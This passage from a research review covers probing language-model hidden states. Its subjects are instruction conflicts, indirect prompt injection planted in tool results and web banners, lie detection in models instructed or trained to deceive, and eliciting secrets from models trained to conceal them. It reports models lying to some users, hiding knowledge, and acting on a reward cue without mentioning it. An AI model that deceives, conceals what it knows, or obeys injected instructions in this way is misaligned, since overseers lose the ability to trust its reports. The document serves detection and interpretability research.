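Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, used better controls. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to answer in JSON (a structured data format) or in plain prose, and swapped which instruction was in the system prompt. They made both outcomes equally common in the data for the probes, which again read the last prompt token. In Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts, the best probe predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97% accuracy at layer 26 of 32. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to about 50%. A classifier given only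 the type of conflict, the style of each prompt and which instruction was in the system prompt reached 80%. Probes reached 95% on Qwen2.5-7B and 93% on gpt-oss-20b.

The 80% may understate how much those facts reveal. A model might choose prose over JSON, and numbered lists over bullet points, regardless of which side asks for them. Which side wins then depends on the type of conflict and the arrangement together, and this linear classifier couldn't represent that interaction, as in the exclusive-or example.

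These probes also detect the effect of the instructions, since their labels record what the model went on to do. If Llama obeys the user, the probes show that its state indicated it would, but not whether the overridden system instruction is still readable.

Other probes at this position can pick up the planned answer instead of what they are meant to detect. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, found that the state at the end of a prompt predicts the length of the reply before the model starts writing it. For Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems, a linear probe was off by 42 tokens on average, compared with 59 for always guessing the median. The prompt's length and vocabulary could provide about half of that gain. A probe for the system prompt "Limit all responses to exactly 3 sentences" could therefore succeed by detecting how long the reply will be.

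Balp-Straffon and colleagues also tested whether changing the states would change the model's behaviour. On four of the conflicts, adding the average of four probe directions at layer 12 raised the share of coherent replies that obeyed the system prompt from 13% to 53%. Adding the direction that best separated the outcomes raised it only to 16%.

### Instructions planted in tool results

When a model uses tools to carry out tasks as an agent, it may open an email that contains an instruction planted by an attacker. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether hidden states reveal that a model has just encountered such text. They tested eight models, from Qwen3.5-2B to Kimi-K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. They applied linear probes to the hidden states at the position right after the marker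 that opens the model's turn, before the model generates anything. They counted a case as positive if the latest tool result contained a planted instruction, whether or not the model obeyed it.

The probes trained on 8 combinations of attack, system prompt and set of tasks. On 16 combinations in which all three were new, their AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979, depending on the model. Directions chosen at random scored 0.46 to 0.59 on average. The best layer varied greatly:

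| Model | Best layer | Layers in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18 | 64 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38 | 78 |

In the other four models, the signal peaked in later layers. Dong and colleagues chose each model's best layer using the same cases on which they report its score, so the scores are slightly inflated. A high score at the best layer doesn't mean that the signal lasts to the final layer.

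The probes transferred well to other material. A probe trained on Qwen3-8B scored 0.965 on cases from two other benchmarks. One trained only on English scored 0.940 on a Chinese version of the tasks, so it probably wasn't just detecting a shared English word. The probes probably weren't detecting a plan to obey either, because they still worked on three models that almost never obeyed the planted instructions.

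A cue that nearly all attacks share could still account for the results. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, showed how badly this can mislead. They placed banners with malicious instructions on web pages shown to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and trained a probe on states from six layers. It told these pages from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. The researchers then put other banners in the same place on the same pages and applied the same probe:

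| Malicious banner compared with | AUROC |
|---|---|
| A coloured rectangle without text | 0.990 |
| A harmless instruction | 0.718 |
| Scrambled characters | 0.489 |

The probe could not distinguish a malicious instruction from gibberish. When Li and colleagues planted instructions in text instead, the probe scored 0.705 and 0.771 on two kinds of source. A classifier given the number of tokens the planted text added scored 1.000, because the clean version had no added text. The test set had only 20 sequences of web actions, and the scrambled banners kept some of the visual style of the attacks, so the result doesn't show that meaning had no effect on the probe.

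Dong and colleagues address this concern by showing that the performance gap between training cases and new cases shrinks with more training data. This is evidence against shortcuts that work only on the training cases, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut that works on both, such as detecting any text addressed to the assistant. Such a shortcut might be acceptable for a security alarm, but success based on it would be weaker evidence that the model represents the planted instruction as a rule.

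### Which controls the studies used

| Simpler explanation | What would exclude it | Who used this control |
|---|---|---|
| A shared word | New wordings, descriptions or another language | Bigoulaeva and colleagues, Ramnauth and Scassellati, Dong and colleagues |
| The topic | The same topic under a different rule | Bigoulaeva and colleagues, in part |
| The planned answer | States from before the question, or labels that don't depend on what the model does | Bigoulaeva and colleagues, Dong and colleagues |
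| Added text or its length | Harmless or scrambled text in the same place | Li and colleagues |

There is little direct evidence on system prompts. Of these studies, only the one by Usama and Chang trained probes to identify the system prompt itself. It used none of the controls in the table, and its system prompts were only a sentence or two long. Attacks that extract system prompts from a model's replies don't show which layer or position held the wording.

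A rule that the question doesn't trigger would make a cleaner test. The system prompt could contain either "If the user asks about refunds, answer in French" or "If the user asks about refunds, answer in German", while the user asks about the weather. The right answer is the same under both rules, so a probe can't identify the rule from the planned answer. If a probe tested on new wordings could distinguish the rules at the last token in the upper layers, that would be good evidence that an unused rule persists there. If it succeeded only at the system prompt's positions, attention could still retrieve the rule from there.

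### Instructions in long conversations

A model might also follow a system prompt less reliably as a conversation grows. This change with length differs from loss with depth, in which a rule is readable at layer 10 but not at layer 30 during the same reply. An example of a change with length is a rule that is readable at layer 20 at the start of the first reply but not at the start of the hundredth.

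Later text leaves the states at the system prompt's positions unchanged, but a longer conversation can make them harder for later positions to use. Suppose an attention head scores one token of the system prompt 7 points higher than every other token, and all the others equally. Its weight on that token is

e⁷ / (e⁷ + n − 1)

where n is the number of tokens so far. The weight is about 52% after 1,000 tokens, 10% after 10,000 and 1% after 100,000. A trained head might avoid this by giving the system prompt a larger lead, and other heads might carry the rule forward through the model's earlier replies. Information disappears outright only if the software drops or summarizes the oldest messages to make room.

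None of these studies followed a system prompt through a long conversation, and the nearest evidence covers a single turn. In Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, Dong and colleagues found that the signal of a planted instruction was strongest near the marker that opens the model's turn. The signal could persist while the model reasoned but weakened after it wrote its next tool call. That weakening may have little to do with distance, since the model's next action was already set by then.

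## Probes for the truth when a model is told or trained to lie

A system prompt can also tell a model to lie. If a model has learned that Tokyo is in Japan but answers "False" when asked whether it is, because the prompt demands wrong answers, its hidden states may still contain the right answer. Researchers look for it with a truth probe, trained to separate true statements from false ones. Truth probes often do worse when the model lies. In several experiments, though, the hidden states still contained the truth, and the probe had learned to detect something else.

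### Models trained to make mistakes

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to lie when given a cue in the prompt. They fine-tuned eight models of up to 12 billion parameters on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, which gave 96 fine-tuned models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. With Bob in the prompt, for example, a model trained on addition accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, and a model trained on reviews calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

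Probes trained to identify the correct answer in Alice prompts mostly continued to follow the truth at middle layers when applied to Bob prompts. At later layers, they sometimes followed the model's false output instead.

To say how much of the truth a probe recovered, Mallen and colleagues calculated

share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice prompts, and the floor is the score of one trained on Bob's answers in Bob prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. When trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones, it scored 0.79, about 75% of the way from the floor of 0.53 to the ceiling of 0.87. These results come from the earliest layer at which a probe came close to its best performance on its training questions, which was usually well before the final layer.

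The late layers also retained information about the truth. When Mallen and colleagues trained new probes on Bob prompts, with the correct answers as labels, the final-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice prompts.

A model may need the correct sum to find Bob's wrong one, which would explain why the correct sum remains. Bob's rule for reviews only requires spotting words from a list, yet the best method recovered 92% of the gap there, compared with 81% for addition, so these models kept a judgement that their answer did not need.

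Mallen and colleagues also noticed that their training labels had two meanings. In an Alice prompt, the correct answer is also the answer that the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to detect either what is correct or what the model will say.

### The instructed answer and the truth

A prompt can create the same conflict without further training. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to label factual statements "True" or "False". One prompt told the model to be truthful, a second gave no such instruction, and a third told it to be deceptive and assess the statement incorrectly. For each prompt and layer, they trained a separate probe on the last-token state to predict the answer the prompt called for. The probes worked well under all three prompts, and accuracy peaked near layer 14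 of 32 in Llama and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma.

Long and colleagues concluded that the model preserves the facts and that later layers switch the word it chooses. The probes do support the first part, since they show that the truth is readable under a deceptive prompt. They can't show where the lie arises, because under any one prompt, predicting the instructed answer and predicting the truth are the same task up to a sign. Under the deceptive prompt, the instructed answer is "True" exactly when the statement is false. If a probe computes

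P(instructed answer is "True") = g(w·h + b)

where g is the usual S-shaped function, then

P(statement is true) = 1 − g(w·h + b) = g(−w·h − b)

Reversing the sign of every weight turns a probe for the fact into a probe for the planned lie with the same accuracy, so the accuracy curves could be identical whether the state held only the fact or only the planned lie.

The models also did not always follow the deceptive prompt. Llama still answered correctly on 10% of affirmative statements and 32% of negated ones, and Gemma on 16% and 44%. On those trials, the model did not give the instructed answer, so these probes don't measure how well the hidden states predict actual lies.

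The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary (16,384 features per layer for Gemma). In Llama, the average features under truthful and deceptive prompts diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16, while those under truthful and neutral prompts stayed close throughout, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Long and colleagues read this as a change in how the model represents truth. But each average covers true and false statements together, so a feature that responded only to the instruction to deceive would shift it, even if the model represented truth exactly as before. Information about truth that a probe can read also need not drive the model's answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues found in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) that, in the same setting, only about 12% of the features that a truth probe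 weighted most were also among those that most affected Gemma's answer.

Probe accuracy varies across layers in a similar way for longer texts. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) had six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters argue for right or wrong answers to exam questions, and trained probes on the final position to distinguish the two kinds of argument. Accuracy was near 50% in early layers, peaked about two thirds of the way up, and then declined slightly. The best probes, on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, exceeded 90% accuracy, while those on the smallest models stayed near chance.

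Boxo and colleagues then removed the direction a probe had found, trained another probe, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. That took about 20 rounds in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. With so many usable directions, a slight decline in a single probe's accuracy is weak evidence that any information has disappeared. The probes may also have detected strained arguments, since the models argued for wrong answers only because the prompt told them to.

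### A game in which truth and obedience come apart

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) designed a game to separate these possibilities. The system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The user also supplies a code that changes on every trial, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the model replies with one letter.

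Each trial has four labels: the true bit, the answer the game prescribes, the letter that expresses the prescribed answer, and the answer the model gives. The table shows the first three for the code above, along with the scores of two imaginary probes. It omits the fourth because that depends on the model.

| User | True bit | Prescribed answer | Prescribed letter | Probe that reads the truth | Probe that reads the prescribed answer |
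|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | L | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | K | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | K | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | L | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe only on ally trials, because the model is honest in them. A probe that reads the truth and a probe that reads the prescribed answer would both fit every example, and more ally trials would not help to choose between them. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". The changing code rules out a probe that reads only the letter, but it does not separate the truth from the prescribed answer. On rival trials, the truth probe is always right about the bit and the prescribed-answer probe is always wrong.

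It follows that training a truth probe on ally trials and training a prescribed-answer probe on them produce the same probe. On rival trials, its two AUROCs must sum to 1. Let s₁ be its score on a random rival trial where the true bit is 1, and s₀ its score on one where the true bit is 0. As a truth probe, it has

AUROC(truth) = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

The prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the true bit is 0, so the positive and negative cases trade places:

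AUROC(prescribed) = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

The two add up to P(s₁ > s₀) + P(s₀ > s₁) + P(s₁ = s₀), which equals 1 because exactly one of these three cases must occur. So a probe that scores 0.25 on the truth scores 0.75 on the prescribed answer, whatever the model computes internally.

### What the probes found

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards for telling allies the truth and lying to rivals, until it lied on every rival trial. At the final layer, truth probes trained on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 over three training runs. Probes trained on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 in all three runs on the same hidden states. Other models gave similar results, with two exceptions at the bottom of the table.

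| Model | Why it lies | False answers to rivals | AUROC, trained on allies | AUROC, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewards, but gives all rivals the same answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
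| Mistral-7B | Rewards, but gives all rivals the same answer | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The truth is still present in the state when the probe scores 0.006. Reversing the probe's sign would give 0.994, so the state still separates the two values of the bit almost perfectly.

But a reversed probe would fail on allies. The true bit is the exclusive-or of the prescribed answer and the user's role, so a linear probe can't recover it for both kinds of user from those two facts alone, as in the French and German example. The probes trained on both kinds of trial succeeded, which suggests that the final state also holds the bit in some other form. Jayabahu did not keep these probes' scores on new ally trials, so we can't confirm that they work for both kinds of user.

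In Gemma, the ally-trained probes detected the truth well through layer 16, began to fail around layer 24 of 42, and scored close to zero at the top. The probes trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 by layer 4 and stayed there. So even for identical hidden states, whether the truth seems to fade with depth depends on the probe's training examples.

A model that always gives the same answer is wrong about half the time, so the false answers from the last two models in the table need not be attempts to lie. The two AUROCs still sum to 1 for these models, yet their ally-trained probes followed the truth. The ambiguity in the labels therefore doesn't force a low score. A probe can learn either reading, and the model and its prompts influence which one it learns.

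Training a model with rewards doesn't seem to hide the truth from probes any better than instructing it to lie. In a simpler version of the game without a code, an ally-trained probe scored 0.000 on a reward-trained Llama-3.1-8B and at least 0.985 on an instructed one. But the instructed model was worse at the game, lying to only 73.5% of rivals. When Jayabahu compared eight pairs of Gemma and Qwen models that all played perfectly, the probe scored 0.000 on both models in every pair.

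Jayabahu also followed three Llama models through reward training. The final-layer probe score stayed at 1.000 until a model was lying to rivals at least 90% of the time, and then the score collapsed. Probes at the best middle layer scored between 0.86 and 1.000 at every checkpoint.

### New probes and frozen probes

Another problem in comparing prompts is that training a new probe for each one changes both the prompt and the probe. Jayabahu varied the wording of the instruction to deceive rivals while keeping the weights of Llama-3.1-8B fixed. New probes, each trained on the ally trials for one wording, had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. This range makes it look as if some wordings reversed the model's representation of the truth.

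A frozen probe, trained once on a reference wording and applied unchanged to 14 others, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. The new and frozen probes differed most on a wording where the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. Both had correctly classified every held-out ally trial for that wording, and both were applied to the same rival states, so the difference came entirely from the probes.

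Probes could also score very differently for wordings that produced almost the same behaviour. Two wordings made the model lie to 80.3% and 80.5% of rivals, but their new probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

### A truth the model must work out

The secret bit is written in the system prompt, so these probes may read a copy that attention has carried to the last position. That would be a good example of earlier text persisting, but a lie detector also has to find facts that the prompt doesn't state.

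The comparison between training sets isn't quite fair either, because the probes trained on both kinds of trial had 700 examples and the ally-trained probes had about 350. Jayabahu did not repeat the test with equal numbers. Training on both kinds also requires truth labels for lies, which a developer who hasn't yet caught a model lying won't have.

Another version of the game addresses the copying problem by making the model infer the bit. One prompt puts 74 items in queue P and 21 in queue Q, and sets the bit to 1 if P holds fewer. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, probes trained on allies and rivals stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 at layer 24. Probes could read a stated bit by layer 4, so the delay suggests that they were reading something the model had computed. Probes trained on two puzzle templates worked on two others, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28 onward.

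The rest of the pattern was weaker. Probes trained on ally trials fell only to 0.374 in Gemma and 0.285 in Qwen2.5-14B. Gemma lied to just 55% of rivals and gave allies the right answer 73% of the time, while Qwen2.5-14B lied to 64% of rivals and gave allies the right answer 86% of the time. In Llama-3.1-8B, even probes trained on both kinds of trial reached only 0.87 and 0.96 at the final layer in two runs. Three attempts to train a model with rewards failed to make it lie only to rivals about a bit it had to infer. The sharp contrast between 0.006 and 1.000 therefore applies only to a truth that the prompt states.

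### Role-play and flattery

A similar confusion affects probes on full-sentence replies. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 replies from three models, which answered either as ordinary assistants or as one of 15 characters who reject known facts, such as a flat-earther. They then placed the true and the false reply to each question after the same character's prompt, so the prompt could not indicate which reply was true.

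They also test whether the probes track truth rather than obedience to instructions. One prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rate the correct "(13)" as more truthful than "[11]", which follows the format but gives the wrong sum. The table shows AUROCs for four of the probes they tried on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe trained on | Replies under the same character | Truth against obedience |
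|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or tell the truth | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after honest and dishonest replies | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements, plus questions where the prompt demands the wrong answer | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probe in the last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own. Its extra questions, like Jayabahu's rival trials, separate truth from obedience in the training data. The 0.976 is better evidence than the 1.000, because the researchers chose the training data to remove the confusion that the obedience test measures. They also added a new topic to the training data, which may have helped.

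Obedience can't be the only problem, because on Gemma 4 31B the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but scored 0.171 on replies under the same character.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) studied lies that flatter the user. The researchers recorded a model's own answers to science questions, then had a user who claimed expertise suggest a different answer, and counted it as a lie when the model switched. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored only about 0.55 on these lies. A single probe trained on all the researchers' datasets did well on each of them, so a shared direction existed despite the earlier failures.

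That shared direction may represent more than factual truth. In one of the datasets, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, and Ying and colleagues labeled true statements as lies because they violate the user's expectation. A probe that fits both these labels and the ordinary ones must also respond to what the user expects.

Training can change how well a truth probe transfers to other kinds of lies. Probes for ordinary truth scored 0.74 on flattering lies in the Llama-3.3-70B base model, but 0.62 in the chat model. Probes trained on flattering lies still detected them almost perfectly in the chat model, which suggests that chat training changed how the model encodes these lies.

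### Lies without an instruction

Models sometimes deceive without being told to, when a situation gives them a reason. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared this spontaneous deception with instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B. Every system prompt described a scenario and stated a relevant fact. Some prompts told the model to be honest or to deceive, while others only gave it an incentive. A separate model judged whether the resulting replies were deceptive. The probes classified the reply as honest or deceptive, so they did not have to identify the fact itself.

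At layer 35, where the probes worked best, those trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception with an AUROC of 0.999. Probes trained on instructed deception detected spontaneous deception with an AUROC of 0.918 at best. The two kinds of deception had partly similar directions in the hidden states of the reply, with a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 by chance. But probes trained on instructed examples were poor at identifying the kind of deception, and classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications as fabrications.

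At the last token of the prompt, a probe trained and tested on spontaneous deception scored only 0.604. When a model is instructed to deceive, the instruction is already in the context at that point, so a probe can succeed by detecting it. When the model has only an incentive, it may not decide to lie until it starts writing. If so, the probe scored low because the model hadn't yet made that decision, and the score doesn't show whether the model still represents the fact. Luikham tested one model, and the labels came from a judge model, which adds some noise. A human rater agreed with the judge on 85% of fabrication ratings and 82% of omission ratings.

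Training a model to lie creates another difficulty, because the model may no longer hold the belief that the lie is supposed to contradict. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might have learned to say it as a reflex. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs their lies were supposed to contradict. If they don't, a truth probe that fails on these models has no such belief to detect.

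Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models that state the hidden belief in their written reasoning. One reasons that the user is female and uses feminine forms in a French translation, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Three detectors that read hidden states or output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on these models. The models had usually just written the belief down, so a missing belief can't easily explain this drop.

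### When a falling score shows loss

What a low score means depends mainly on the examples that the researcher used to train the probe.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| A probe trained only on honest examples scores far below 0.5 on lies | The states still separate true from false. The probe may have followed the prescribed answer all along, so the score shows neither loss nor a change of coding. |
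| A probe trained only on honest examples scores about 0.5 on lies | The test can't tell. The truth may be missing, coded differently or mixed with the prescribed answer. |
| A probe trained on honest and lying examples fails in a new setting, where a new truth-labelled probe succeeds | The coding differs between the two settings. |
| A new probe trained on truth-labelled lies fails too | That kind of probe can't recover the truth there. Loss is possible. |

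In Jayabahu's experiments, the model coded a stated bit differently from an inferred one. Probes trained on allies and rivals with a stated bit scored as low as 0.282 when applied unchanged to the inferred bit, while new probes trained on the inferred bit reached 1.000 by layer 24. A frozen probe therefore isn't always the better choice.

It is much harder to show that information has been lost. At layers 8 and 16 of Gemma, even new probes trained on truth labels scored close to chance on the inferred bit, at 0.442 and 0.530. Yet other linear probes at the same layers perfectly decoded which of the two quantities was larger and the direction of the rule. The exclusive-or of those two facts gives the bit, so the state still contained the information needed to compute it.

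To show convincingly that the truth is lost, an experiment would need a decoder that can combine such facts, enough truth-labelled lies to train it, and evidence that the same method works at a lower layer. It would also have to test the earlier positions, because attention could still retrieve the truth from there. None of these experiments does all of this.

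## What layer and position mean for methods that elicit hidden knowledge

The secret bit in Jayabahu's game was usually in the system prompt, but much of the knowledge researchers hope to elicit from a model is not in any prompt. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, "Canberra" has to come from the weights, where training stored it. We can learn little about such knowledge from evidence that layers preserve the prompt.

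### Why a complete record of the prompt is not enough

The injectivity theorem implies that the last-token state practically always determines the prompt, but not that the state contains what the model has learned about the prompt's subject. A prompt trivially determines itself, yet the words "What is the capital of Australia?" do not contain the answer. Neither do the embeddings in row 0, which identify every word before any layer has run.

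Mutual information can't tell a question from its answer either. Let X be a question about a randomly chosen historical figure's birthday, and let Z be whether it falls in the first or second half of the year. Each person has one birthday, so X determines Z, and

I(Z; X) = H(Z)

In this sense the question already carries all the information about the answer, because anyone who knew every birthday could get from one to the other. No layer can add to it. What a layer can add is usable information. A linear probe on row 0 that learned from 1,000 people would have to guess about anyone else, while a probe on a higher row might succeed if the model had retrieved the birthday by then. (If the researcher tests the probe on the same 1,000 people, it may have memorized them, and the knowledge then comes from the researcher's labels.)

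The rule that a whole row can't gain information with depth assumes fixed weights, so it doesn't apply when the unknown is what the weights contain. Suppose a researcher trains one copy of a model to keep the word "gold" secret and another to keep "moon" secret, without changing the embeddings. The researcher tosses a coin to choose which copy to run, and would give either one the same prompt. Row 0 carries 0 bits about the secret word, but higher rows can carry up to 1 bit because their weights differ between the copies.

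So a stored fact may be missing from a row even though nothing was lost between layers. The model may not have retrieved it yet, or this prompt may never make the model retrieve it.

Some work suggests that models retrieve more than they express. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines a model as having hidden knowledge if some method of scoring answers from its internal states identifies the right ones better than any method that scores them from its outputs. Internal scores revealed more knowledge in all three models tested, with an average relative gap of 40%. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) answers "Mostly Not", so the size of the gap is in dispute. Ranking supplied answers is also easier than recalling one, because the model only has to recognize the right answer.

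### What the main methods read

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a probe that needs no truth labels. They turned each question into a pair of statements, one for each possible answer, and trained the probe on the model's hidden states for both. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two statements being true, training minimizes

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

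The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to both statements. Truth satisfies both terms because exactly one statement in each pair is true. So does any other property that holds for exactly one statement, such as being the answer the model is about to give. The method therefore has the same labelling ambiguity as supervised truth probes, but has no labels to resolve it.

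The logit lens turns the state at one position into a list of likely words, and a sparse autoencoder turns it into a list of active features. Newer methods train a second language model to take hidden states as input and describe them in sentences. All of these require the researcher to choose a layer and a position. Methods that use only prompts or further training avoid that choice, because they are meant to get the model itself to retrieve the knowledge and write it down.

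### Models trained to keep a secret

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compares these approaches on three kinds of model that use a secret but do not reveal it when asked.

| Secret | Where it is stored | Layer read | Positions read |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word, such as "gold", that the model gives hints about | Weights | 32 of 42 | The markers that open the model's turn |
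| The user's gender, which shapes the model's advice | Weights | 23 of 42 | First-person pronouns in the user's question |
| An instruction about style, written in Base64 (a standard encoding of text) | Prompt | 50 of 80 | The encoded instruction |

The researchers chose the layers for the first two models by experiment. For the third model, they used layer 50 because it was the only layer with a public sparse autoencoder.

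Like the encrypted message in Xu and colleagues' example, the third secret must be decoded before a simple reader can use it. The model does this decoding, so its computation matters even though the secret is in the prompt.

A smaller language model, the auditor, tried to guess the secret from one exchange. On ordinary requests, such as for a hint or for health advice, it succeeded more often in most settings when it was also given words from the logit lens or features from a sparse autoencoder. The same readings from the original models, before they had learned any secret, generally did not help, except for a small benefit with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. This control shows that the readings helped by revealing the secret, not just by giving the auditor more words to choose from.

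When the auditor asked for the secret directly, prompting worked better than reading hidden states. One prompting method started the model's reply and let the model complete it, and another had the model write the user's next message. With either method, the auditor found the user's gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time. No method worked well for the secret word, though some did better when the researchers asked for it in another language.

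Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving its secret. "I can't tell you" is the right reply whether the secret word is "gold" or "moon". A tool may then read the best layer and position and still find nothing, because the secret is in the weights and the prompt has not brought it into the hidden states.

Prompting can fail because of how the reply starts, much as other methods can fail because of the layer chosen. In a validation test on the gender models, ten ways of starting the reply revealed the gender between 45% and 88% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

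In an earlier version of the benchmark, the secret training for models with a secret word or gender included no unrelated conversations. This biased the models' hidden states towards the secret and made the secret word unrealistically easy to read. The researchers then added ten times as many unrelated examples as secret-related ones.

### Knowledge that censorship hides

Models trained to censor certain subjects offer a more natural test. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models that often refuse to answer questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or answer them falsely. The models sometimes answer correctly, so they must have learned at least some of the facts. The researchers had GPT-5.2 generate 960 questions, and tested the methods on 90 of those that Qwen3-32B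 answered least accurately. They compiled more than 1,500 relevant facts from an uncensored model's answers.

Three approaches worked best on the two main models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. They were having the model continue a plain document instead of a chat, putting examples of truthful answers in the prompt, and training the model on honest answers about other subjects. After this training, the smaller model revealed 73% of the facts across ten answers per question, up from 26%. The training data did not mention the censored subjects, so the facts must have been in the weights already.

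Honesty may not be the main reason these methods work. Examples of ordinary conversations and training on a standard collection of instructions and replies also made answers more truthful. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that such methods may weaken the model's ability to hide information. The first two approaches also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, but no method removed every falsehood. Having the model write the user's message, which had worked well on models trained to keep a secret, did worse here than asking normally.

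The researchers then tried to detect false answers. The simplest method was to show the model its own answer as if another model had written it, and ask whether it was accurate. This worked nearly as well as an uncensored model. Linear probes did worse than this method on the larger model (reading layer 47) and about as well on the smaller one (reading layer 20). The probes use less compute because the model doesn't have to write out an assessment.

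Casademunt and colleagues take the probes' success as further evidence that the models represent whether their censored statements are true, but the training data make this uncertain. Each training pair used the same statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, once after a request for accurate information and once after a request for false information. Because the statement's truth never varied within a pair, the probe may have learned to detect an intention to deceive. Such a probe could be just as useful for catching lies, but it would not show where the model holds the fact. The model's own correct assessments are better evidence that it knows the fact.

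The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder to look for censored facts. Most of its features were closely tied to the words that activated them, and the researchers found no evidence that the method worked for elicitation.

### Models that describe hidden states

A description in sentences could reveal knowledge that nobody thought to train a probe for. The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, consists of two models. One turns a hidden state h into a text z, and the other tries to rebuild the state from the text alone. Training reduces the average of

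‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt state. The researchers read a layer about two thirds of the way up, and the rebuilt states reproduced 60–80% of the variance.

This measure of success has the weakness discussed at the start of this section. The rebuilding model starts as a copy of the target model's lower layers, so a description that repeated the prompt could let it recompute the state. That description would score almost perfectly but reveal nothing the model knows beyond the prompt. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can identify a state while wrongly explaining what the state does.

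In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a natural language autoencoder that reads twelve neighbouring positions at once. Its descriptions copied an average of 11 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with about 3 for the standard version. A rebuilding model given only the last twelve tokens of the text, with no description, reproduced 64% of the variance. In their other versions, descriptions became less informative about a book's historical period late in training, even as the rebuilt states continued to improve.

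Some descriptions of hidden states capture information that affects the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but descriptions of its hidden states did mention it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and rebuilt the hidden state from each version. Adding the difference between the two rebuilt states to the model's state at one position in the system prompt produced more odd numbers than adding a random vector. This is good evidence that the model used the information about the reward, but that information was in the prompt.

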